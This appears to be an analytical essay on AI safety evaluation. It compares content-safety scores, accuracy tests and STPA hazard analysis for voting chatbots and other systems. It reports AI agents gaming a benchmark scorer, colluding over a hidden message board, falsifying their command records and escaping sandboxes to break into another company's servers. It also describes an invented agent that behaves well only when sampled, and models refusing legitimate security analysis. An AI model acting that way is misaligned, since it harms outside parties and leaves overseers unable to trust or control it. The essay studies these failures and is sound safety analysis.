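Suppose a chatbot tells a voter that registration closes on October 13, when the deadline in the voter's state is October 5. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists prohibited uses of Claude, including spreading misleading information about voting processes. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) forbids users to interfere with elections or discourage people from voting. Both sets of rules are mainly about misuse. A voter who asks about a deadline isn't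 misusing the chatbot, so a mistaken reply would probably break neither company's rules.

The reply would almost certainly count as safe under a content-safety score such as OpenAI's main metric, because a registration date is neither harassment nor help with a crime.

Anthropic has an election test that measures whether Claude declines harmful requests and complies with legitimate ones. It consists of 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake in 600. In the June test by de la Fuente and colleagues, the same model gave accurate and complete answers to only 64% of ordinary voting questions in English. Both results can be correct, but anyone who took the 99.8% as a measure of accuracy would greatly overestimate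 how well the model answers voters' questions.

Anthropic also checked how often its models searched the web when asked about the midterms. Sonnet 4.6 did so for 95% of more than 600 prompts. Anthropic concluded that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test doesn't fully support this because it recorded whether the model searched, not whether its answer was right. If Sonnet skipped searches at the same rate in the June test, skipped searches could explain at most about 5 of the 36 percentage points by which it fell short.

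A laboratory could add "false information about voting" to its content policy. Its graders would then need to know the correct deadline in every state. They can usually recognise an insult from the text alone, but they can't tell from the text whether "October 13" is the correct deadline.

### What an accuracy test catches

An accuracy test would catch the wrong deadline if somebody had looked up the right one. De la Fuente and colleagues compiled correct answers from official sources before grading the chatbots' replies. An AI model then compared the replies with these answers to flag possible problems, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

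Their grading scale partly depends on what could happen to the voter. An answer whose main point is correct still counts as incomplete if someone who followed it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. This makes the output test close to an analysis of losses. But when they estimate how many answers could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote, they count only the 12% that were outdated or inaccurate. By their own definition, an incomplete answer could also cause someone to lose their vote, so the relevant figure may be closer to 29%.

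States United had a similar problem with its second round of tests. It found no factual errors, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete almost 90% of the time, so voters would not have learned about everyone who was running.

Refusals are even easier to miss, because they contain no wrong facts and usually don't break any content policy. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that 32% of the Spanish voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. The researchers noticed this difference because they counted refusals separately. A product that declined more often could look better on both accuracy and content safety while telling voters less.

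Some researchers already treat wrong answers about voting as a safety problem. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) describes its work as safety testing for a particular domain. Experts rated half of the answers from five models inaccurate and 40% harmful. Although those models are long out of date, the study shows that an output test can assess harm without relying on a laboratory's content policy. The experts still based their harm ratings on the text of the answers.

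### A short STPA of a voting assistant

The following STPA is an invented illustration for a generic chatbot with web search. None of these companies or researchers carried it out. It starts with two losses:

L-1: An eligible voter does not cast a ballot, or officials do not count it

L-2: The public loses trust in the election

L-2 is on the list partly because election officials would probably insist on it. Bode and Groome report that officials think of trust as their most valuable asset. The system is the chatbot service, including the model, its search tool and the developer's staff, and it has two hazards:

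H-1: The service gives a voter instructions that do not match the rules for that voter's election and place of residence [L-1, L-2]

H-2: The service leaves a voter who asks how to vote without current official information [L-1]

H-1 depends on both the answer and who receives it. The same registration deadline can be right for a voter in Ohio and wrong for one in Texas. In the worst case, the voter asks on the last day of registration and checks no other source. H-2 covers refusals that would pass under a content-safety score. A service that refuses every question never enters H-1, but it is in H-2 unless it also directs voters to an official source.

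The control structure extends beyond the service, because officials supply the rules and voters act on the answers:

| Controller | Directs | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election officials | Voters, and the developer only by request | Publish rules and dates, ask for corrections | Voters' questions and complaints, rejected ballots |
| Developer | Model and search tool | Choose data sources, write instructions, add safeguards | Test results, users' complaints |
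| Model | Search tool | Send a query | Web pages |
| Model | Voter | Give instructions, link to an official site, decline | What the voter types |
| Voter | The voter's own registration and ballot | Register, post a ballot, go to a polling place | Confirmation or rejection from officials |

Officials know when they reject a late ballot, and the voter may find out, but the table lists no way for this information to reach the developer. Leveson and Thomas point out that a control structure can show feedback going to someone who can't act on it. Here, officials may hear from several voters who got the same wrong date, but only the developer can change the chatbot.

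The analysts then look for unsafe control actions. One of each type could be:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model gives neither instructions nor an official link when a voter asks in Spanish how to register | H-2 |
| Given | The model gives the previous election's deadline when the date has changed | H-1 |
| Mistimed or out of order | The developer corrects a wrong deadline only after it has passed | H-1 |
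| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The model ends its instructions before a required step, such as signing the ballot envelope, when the voter is about to post a ballot | H-1 |

A test of single answers would not cover the entry about the developer, because that entry concerns how quickly somebody reacts to a mistake.

### Three ways to a lost vote

In one loss scenario, the model gives the previous election's deadline because its data is out of date. It may have answered from its training data without searching, or the search may have returned an old page. Anthropic has known about the first possibility since at least 2024, when it introduced a pop-up that sent voters to another website. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes the company's explanation that the model was not trained often enough to provide real-time election information. Even with web search enabled,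 20% of DeepSeek's English answers in De la Fuente and colleagues' study relied on information from past elections.

Bad data can spread through search, as a case of invented opinion polls shows. Wedgewood Polls admitted on October 20 that it had been making up its data. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports 869 AI answers from July 24 to October 20 that quoted Wedgewood's polls. None of them cited the firm's own website, and most cited sites that collect polls from many firms. An old voting deadline could reach a chatbot in the same way, through a site that had copied it from officials and never updated it.

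One fix is to give the model a regularly updated source. Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors changes. OpenAI announced on October 20 that this information was live in ChatGPT. The researchers had collected the answers behind the October error rates by that day, so ChatGPT's rate of one in ten is weak evidence of whether the fix worked. Asking the same questions again afterwards would be a better test.

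A safeguard can also exist on one interface but be missing from another. When people ask about registration or polling places on Claude's website, Anthropic shows them a banner linking to TurboVote, a voting resource run by Democracy Works. Suppose a newspaper builds a voting guide on Claude through the developer interface, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model, and doesn't add a similar link. Its readers would get the model's answer without the banner.

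The same gap can distort a test. De la Fuente and colleagues queried five of their six models through developer interfaces, which they acknowledge may lack the election safeguards in the companies' own apps, so their results may differ from what most voters see. But if voters also use products built on a developer interface, a missing safeguard is a danger to them as well as a flaw in the test. An analyst could require anyone who offers voting information through that interface to include an official link.

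Bernard describes the banner as an addition to the model's usual reply, so it wouldn't correct a wrong answer. It could still prevent a lost vote if the voter clicked on it. A test that grades only the reply would not count this, and could make the whole product look more dangerous than it is.

In the third scenario, a county moves a polling place a week before the election, and the chatbot keeps giving the old address. A clerk learns of the mistake from voters who went to the old location, but doesn't know whom to tell at the company. The clerk updates the county's website and hopes the search tool will find the new page. There is some evidence that this could happen. According to Bode and Groome, the policy analyst Isabel Linzer sees a sizable gap in communication between AI companies and election officials. Her main concern was that officials lack access to useful technology, so her observation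 doesn't establish that they have no way to report errors.

An address for reporting errors would not be enough on its own, because the mistake matters only until the polls close. The developer might be required to correct a confirmed error, or replace the answer with an official link, before the date it affects. If retraining the model would take a month, the developer needs a faster fix.

### What the numbers and the scenarios contribute

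The output test provided the evidence of a problem. The STPA produces no error rate, so it can't show whether the model gives an old deadline in one answer in ten or one in ten million. It also can't show that Claude made more mistakes than ChatGPT, a comparison that helps in deciding where to look first.

The analysis also has the advantage of hindsight, because published accounts of the tests had already reported the stale data, the refusals in Spanish and the possibility of missing safeguards. The example therefore can't show that an STPA team would have found them beforehand. STPA also isn't needed to see that companies should talk to election officials, which de la Fuente and colleagues also recommend.

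But the error rate alone doesn't help Anthropic much in choosing a fix. An error rate of one in three could come from skipped searches, old web pages, or a model that misreads good pages, and each would need a different fix. Researchers can use the scenarios to decide what to check. The scenarios also include the clerk's problem, which grading more answers would not reveal.

The costs differ as well. For an accuracy test, researchers have to find the correct answers for each state and update them when the rules change. An STPA of this size would probably take much less than the few engineer-weeks that Google's engineers typically spend on an analysis, but the fixes it suggests need continuing work from several organisations:

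| Description | What it records | Fixes it suggests | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-safety score | Whether an answer breaks the developer's policy | None, because a wrong deadline passes | Cheap to repeat, but misses the problem |
| Accuracy test | How many answers are wrong, outdated or incomplete, and for which products and languages | Improve the model or its search, or decline and link to officials | Researchers must keep the correct answers current, and declining gives voters less direct help |
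| STPA | How a wrong or missing answer could cost someone a vote, and who could prevent it | Use data that officials help maintain, require official links on every interface, let officials report errors | Somebody must maintain the data, outside developers must add the links, and officials and companies need staff to handle reports |

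## Where harmful outputs and actual losses come apart

An answer that gives the wrong voting deadline can pass a content-safety test and still keep someone from voting. Graders also object to some outputs that hurt nobody. There are four combinations, including the two in which the grader's judgement matches the result. Three of the examples below are actions by AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing in 2026. Some of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

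| | A loss follows | No loss follows |
|---|---|---|
| A grader would object | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers and download private code | Agents falsify the record of their own commands in small trials |
| A grader would see nothing wrong | A model writes a friendly email, and a criminal adds a link that steals the reader's password | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |

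Laboratories cannot count harmful outputs instead of losses, because the two do not always occur together. Scoring outputs would count the falsified records against the model and the email in its favour. The penalty for the falsified records is reasonable even though nobody suffered, because an agent that can hide a trivial command might later hide a serious one. The note is the easiest example to overlook because it looked innocent and did no damage, but two months later agents were using similar messages to plan the break-in.

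### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about AI safety have no answer until somebody specifies where and how people will use the model. Their argument, which is mainly about misuse, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model doesn't have this information, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
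3. Therefore, developers can't prevent misuse by working on the model alone.

Their main example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may only mention an urgent deadline at work. The malicious content is in the linked web page or the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails.

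Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the first premise has exceptions. Sexual images of children are unacceptable whatever anyone does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without a person's consent as another exception, until a reader pointed out that the model doesn't have the information to determine whether the person consented. Many developers refuse to let their models generate any nude images, and they think this is worthwhile because users lose much less than they would if models refused to write any emails.

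Developers can reasonably refuse a whole class of outputs without knowing who is asking if the outputs are dangerous in nearly every setting and few people have a good reason to want them. Unlike friendly emails, complete working instructions for a weapon of mass destruction meet both conditions.

The second premise is weaker than it was in 2024, because models now receive more context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that let the model use signs of serious danger from earlier chats in later ones. In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved the rate of safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50%, for example, could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from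 60% to 90%.

Extra context helps mainly with people who reveal something about their intentions. A fraudster can open a new account and say nothing about the purpose of an email.

It follows only that safety is not a property of the model alone. Changing the model is sometimes the best way to prevent a loss, and in that limited sense safety is sometimes a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless, so they disagree with this less than their title suggests. *Position* (2026), a paper on setting hard limits to what AI systems can do, recommends combining controls on the training data, on what the model learns, and on the finished system's inputs, outputs and actions. Each kind of control can fail in characteristic ways when developers use it by itself.

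Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. Email scanners can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account together, which gives it much more evidence than judging each one separately.

The company loses that second option if it releases the model for anyone to download and run, because it can no longer see requests, ban users or add filters. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on safeguards, describes such models as perhaps the most important place to apply safeguards research. Safeguards inside the model matter more after an open release, but they are also easier to defeat, since skilled users can often remove a downloaded model's safety training with moderate effort.

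Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that open and closed release might not differ much in safety, though they want separate evidence for each kind of misuse. For example, they and their colleagues found little added risk from people using open models to detect software vulnerabilities automatically. That finding needs updating now that OpenAI's agents have found and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach comparable ability soon.

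### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Much of this disagreement comes from the different habits of two communities. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in its context of use. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit how hard it touches frail residents. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

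"Upstream" safety is the safety work done by developers of general-purpose models. They test for capabilities such as helping someone make a bomb or evading human control, largely without considering a particular application. They also worry about a wider range of harms than traditional engineers do, and they change their products much faster.

McDermid and colleagues use an electric car motor to explain why it is difficult to analyse a component without its context. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one for the rear axle, or some combination. Analysing the motor by itself means covering every arrangement, which is more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

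Failure rates are also hard to interpret without context. Traditional engineers may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours, while jailbreaks have succeeded tens of percent of the time in tests of AI models. McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that the models are unacceptably dangerous, because the danger depends on how they are used. A jailbroken recipe assistant might swear at its user, whereas a jailbroken agent with access to a hospital's records could do much more damage.

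They think the two communities could help each other. Upstream researchers know a lot about how models go wrong, for example by performing worse in unfamiliar conditions. Engineers could use this knowledge to ask specific questions about a self-driving car, such as whether differences between French and German road signs could lead it onto an unsafe path.

Downstream engineers know about common-mode failures, in which supposedly independent parts fail in the same way at the same time. Two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so a safeguard built on one may miss the other's mistakes. Output scores may be unreliable for the same reason, since laboratories often use one AI model to grade another.

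In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) side more firmly with the engineers, distinguishing "safe AI" from "safe use of AI". Engineers treat AI that only handles a car's vision as an untrusted part and surround it with checks. But when a language model does nearly all the work, people tend to expect the model itself to be trustworthy. They consider this the opposite of what safety requires, because nobody understands in detail how such a model works.

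They would rather rely on external monitors, separate compartments and designs that fail safely. Their precedent is aviation, where the FAA certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*).

A general-purpose chatbot is difficult to fit into this scheme because it has no single function to certify. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that for many of its tasks it is hard even to specify a correct answer. They also expect that checking an AI's output will often require more AI. They want the checker to differ from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable, which would reduce common-mode failures.

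But they go too far in urging engineers to "stop trying to align AI models". External checks work much better if the model doesn't search for ways around them. OpenAI had tested the sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) meant to confine its agents, but the agents escaped through unknown flaws. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### Harmless pieces and long conversations

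Some disinformation, like the friendly email, causes a loss only in combination with something else. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a model that refuses every request for false information. A propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased reluctance to get vaccinated about 50 times as much as false information did.

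People can also combine the work of several models. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, discusses evidence that making one model safer doesn't determine what people can do with several. Each developer might see only innocent requests and give its own model a perfect score. The hazard comes from the combination, which may be visible only to someone downstream, such as the company that runs the email scanner or the social media site. Analysts who draw the system boundary around one model will miss this hazard, whether they grade outputs or use STPA.

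Other losses build up over time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after several cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledges that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. Graders could catch that answer by reading the whole conversation, but not by testing only the first reply.

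OpenAI's other example would be harder to grade. Someone who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model might treat this as playful, respond with curiosity and subtly reinforce the belief. This could happen without any single reply breaking a rule, and if the person crashed, OpenAI might never connect the accident with the chat.

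The laboratories' tests of whole conversations may catch some of these problems, but even ideal replies may not protect someone in serious danger, who may need help from another person.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announces a safeguard of this kind. Adults can name a friend, relative or caregiver, whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers find cause for concern. The feature adds a control action without changing the model's replies, so a score for those replies would not reflect its benefits or weaknesses. One weakness is that people have to enrol in advance, and those most in need of help may not do so.

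### When refusal or silence does the damage

A refusal usually passes a content-safety test, but it can leave someone without help they need. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how this happened during its investigation of the July break-in. Its security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and first tried leading commercial models. The providers' guardrails, which couldn't distinguish the victim of an attack from the attacker, blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands.

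The team switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it ran on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it had lost to the refusals, so the damage may have been small. A company without suitable computers might have had to do the work by hand while attackers were still in its systems. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Providers could keep the safeguards and verify security teams in advance, much as the pharmacy could give doctors information it withholds from anonymous customers.

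A company can also stay silent about what its safeguards detect. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to the broadcaster DW, OpenAI's abuse detection had identified her ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but didn't inform the police.

Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. They decided not to, and her activity didn't meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her.

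People still dispute who decided not to call the police and why. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to call them. OpenAI denies the allegations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the attorney general of British Columbia, which has also sued OpenAI, as saying that the company would not give the government the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Without them, outsiders can't judge whether any of ChatGPT's replies were harmful. It is also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

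Even so, better scores for ChatGPT's replies would not have changed the company's decision about the police. An STPA could include that decision as a control action, and analysts would then have to consider when reporting someone is unsafe as well as when not reporting them is. A company that reports people too readily may bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

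The Hugging Face incident happened during an internal test, and the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The incident doesn't fit neatly into either upstream or downstream safety, because OpenAI was measuring its models' capabilities, which is an upstream activity, but the test was itself a use of the models and could do damage.

The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's developers had included some impossible tasks by mistake, and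 many of the agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

On July 8, one agent set up an unauthorised message board in a shared service that OpenAI's agents used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and tried to find a general way to fool the program that scored their answers. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

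The agents could already produce answers that would have passed, but they kept going because they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successfully falsified records, all on a small scale.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

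OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some agents that declined to take part in the attack because it was unethical. Another agent noted that it shouldn't damage an outside company's systems and paused. It continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and analysed them by relying heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation. The evidence about missing controls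 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI's blog post and Axios's summary of the company's technical report describe several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
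| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| July 4–8 | Heavy activity by agents put the shared software service out of action | Security staff closed a known gap and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
| July 8–13 | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody intervened, and OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these tests |
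| July 19 | An alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began to stop the tests and connected them to the break-in the next day |

The May and June observations were feedback, in STAMP's terms, but they didn't lead to an effective control action. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when staff must report concerns, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it.

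Hugging Face had a similar gap. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on autonomous AI misbehaviour, its security software correctly connected the first signs of the attack but didn't rate the alert serious enough to notify the on-call team. The main intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face says it has improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

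### What anyone could have known beforehand

A content-safety score could hardly have predicted the break-in, because the agents' task was to attack software and a grader had to know which software they were allowed to attack. A test of agents' actions could have been more useful. After the incident, OpenAI created a test that measures how often a model compromises the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. OpenAI could have run such a test before July, and the result would have been a good reason not to run the evaluation without those protections.

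Testing agents one at a time would still have missed part of the danger. The agent that paused might have passed such a test, since it went ahead only after another agent told it to. Adding up the failure rates of separate agents doesn't predict what they will do once they can communicate, just as testing each valve at Moerdijk would not have predicted the explosion.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may overstate what was possible in July, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour.

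An STPA team could have started with the loss "damage to another organisation's systems or data" and the hazard "an agent under test can act on computers outside the test". The team would then have asked how staff would learn that an agent had left its sandbox, and who could stop the test. Both questions would have led the team to real gaps. STPA assumes the worst case, so the team could have asked these questions without knowing which flaws the agents would exploit.

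This analysis is easy to write in hindsight. A team working in April might have drawn the agents as separate boxes with no connection between them, because OpenAI had configured them that way and had tested the sandboxes. Researchers had already applied the method to similar dangers in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which appeared seven months before the break-in. But identifying general causes of loss of control is much easier than predicting that 1,200 agents would connect through a service for installing software.

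A completed analysis could also have made OpenAI too confident. Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed a STAMP model is, the more likely people are to mistake passing the analysis for having a safe system. A detailed diagram of well-tested sandboxes might have had this effect.

By late May, however, some of OpenAI's staff had seen the message board, so the company no longer needed to predict it. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post from the same day says they "should have".

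The on-call staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27 didn't know what would happen in July. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, and what would have been lost by stopping the evaluation. OpenAI's new procedure makes such decisions easier. If responders to one of the most severe alerts can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they can't say what damage it might do.

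## What hazard analyses of AI systems have found, and where they fall short

Researchers had been applying STPA to AI systems for several years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Most published analyses concern more ordinary technology, such as a score that pharmacists look up or an assistant that reschedules meetings.

### Risk scores, face matches and medical alarms

Every US state has a programme for monitoring prescriptions of drugs such as opioids, and about half of these programmes use machine learning to score each patient's risk of misusing the drugs. Doctors and pharmacists see the score when deciding whether to prescribe or dispense a drug. Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to a system of this kind in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023). They couldn't examine a real one, so they relied on manuals, legal documents and earlier research.

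They began with about 30 losses and merged them into five groups: death, injury or disability; unequal treatment; social or economic injury; worse healthcare; and pressure on patients to turn to crime or unsafe treatment. Their 11 hazards include over-prescribing, under-prescribing and doctors abandoning patients. They then examined two of the system's seven main control loops and found 13 unsafe control actions. For example, a patient without a score gets a zero by default, which could lead a doctor to over-prescribe to someone prone to addiction.

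The most important finding is that the programmes exist to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores are designed to reduce drug diversion (roughly, the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs). Less diversion need not mean fewer deaths. If several doctors turn away a patient in pain because of a high score, the patient may buy something more dangerous on the street. Overdose deaths rose nationally while diversion fell, although the spread of illegal fentanyl could also explain this.

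Other researchers had already noticed the mismatch. Jatho and colleagues say that it came up in the first steps of STPA, whereas the earlier researchers needed substantial research to find it. But a problem is easier to find once others have described it.

For error rates, Jatho and colleagues cite the economist Angela Kilby, who studied models built from similar data. Only 11% of the patients with the top 1% of scores needed help, and those patients made up 37% of everyone who did. In a population of 100,000, the top 1% would therefore include 110 patients who needed help and 890 who didn't, and would miss about 187 others who needed it.

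The same paper covers facial recognition in criminal justice. It lists four losses to society, such as loss of justice and privacy, and five to individuals, such as physical harm or missing out on a job because of a wrongful arrest. The 21 hazards include wrongful warrants and investigators who trust the software too much. The 32 unsafe control actions all concern developers' decisions, such as not choosing measures of success that account for social and ethical effects.

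In one loss scenario, the software picks out someone who merely looks like the person in a photograph. A witness confirms the match, and the police arrest the wrong person. The witness's confirmation is less independent than it seems, because software that searches for lookalikes tends to find people whom witnesses also mistake for the person in the photograph.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, wrote a guide to STPA for AI developers without safety training. They based it on three cases and drew three system boundaries in each, covering different stages of development and use:

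| System | Losses | One unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Death or injury, lost time, the doctor's reputation, privacy | Developers train the model on data that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis |
| Automatic insulin dosing | Death or injury, quality of life, efficiency, money | The pump doesn't release enough insulin when the patient needs it |
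| Image generator for storyboards | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality, reputation | Developers set a safety filter's threshold badly, so harmful prompts get through |

In the sepsis example, the system should warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, but a model trained on signs of their suspicion might perform well in evaluations and then flag only patients they already suspect have it.

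Drawing the control structure also led the analysts to ask whether doctors could ignore the warning. If they can, the warning is feedback, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model controls the doctor and a false alarm becomes more dangerous. In all three cases, the analysts found missing feedback between teams, such as between the people who collect a dataset and those who train a model on it.

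### From hazards to enforceable rules

Hong and colleagues analysed a trail-recommendation assistant that had few safeguards, so they used its hazards to design new ones. One was a dashboard for monitoring the assistant's performance. When they applied the later steps of STPA to this design, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at the dashboard. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a monthly check that the operator was still paying attention.

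They designed safeguards for only three of their 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. They didn't pursue the hazard of recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which seems much more likely to kill someone. They were trying to illustrate the method, but an analyst who ranked hazards by their losses would probably have started with that one.

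In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) turn hazards into rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then mentions the medical appointment in its email to Bob, even though every tool has worked correctly and nobody has attacked the system.

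The analysis starts with the stakeholders. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. The analysts then look for behaviour that could lead to these losses, such as putting private information in an email, and write two requirements:

REQ1: Emails about an event contain only its essential details, without private information such as personal reasons for a change, unless the user authorises it

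REQ2: Whenever the agent changes an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending

A language model could interpret "essential" in many ways, so the next step is to replace the requirements with specifications that a program can check:

SPEC1: An event's details are private from anyone who isn't attending it, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email contains information that is private from its recipient

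SPEC2: Directly after each change to an event, the agent sends one email to every person attending

SPEC1 protects the user even if no model recognises the appointment as sensitive. Bob isn't attending it, so the program withholds its title from him, just as it would for a haircut. Developers can then assign possible actions to four lists:

| List | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
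| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Putting private data in an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Emailing each person attending after a change |
| Allowlist | Permits the action without asking | Sending the first notification to each person |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information that the recipient may need |

The program has to be separate from the agent, check every use of a tool before it happens, and be able to identify private data. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools, has only a few optional labels for this. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is trustworthy.

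In the last step, they described a simplified version of the system in Alloy, a language for checking designs logically. Alloy searched all sequences of actions up to a limited length. Without the rules, it quickly found a sequence in which private data reached an outside email. It found none with the rules in place, and the agent could still create an event, move it and notify everyone.

This is stronger evidence than a list of plausible hazards, but it applies only to the simplified design. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in real software, and a wrong label could still let private data through. The two specifications can also conflict. SPEC2 requires the agent to tell Bob the new meeting time, but a strict reading of SPEC1 would forbid this because the time depends on the private appointment, so someone has to decide that the time is harmless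 to share.

### Losing control of an AI system

Two more recent analyses look at how people might lose control of AI. In December 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offered a list of AI-specific causes that analysts can use as prompts, and tried it on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and can update the agent or take it out of service. Doing either too late is one unsafe control action.

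In one scenario, the agent predicts which chats the staff will sample and follows instructions only on those. In another, the agent ignores the terms it was told to flag because it has found better signs of a plot. The staff notice and correct this, which makes the agent more likely to miss an attack. A sample can therefore make a dangerous agent look safe or a good one look faulty.

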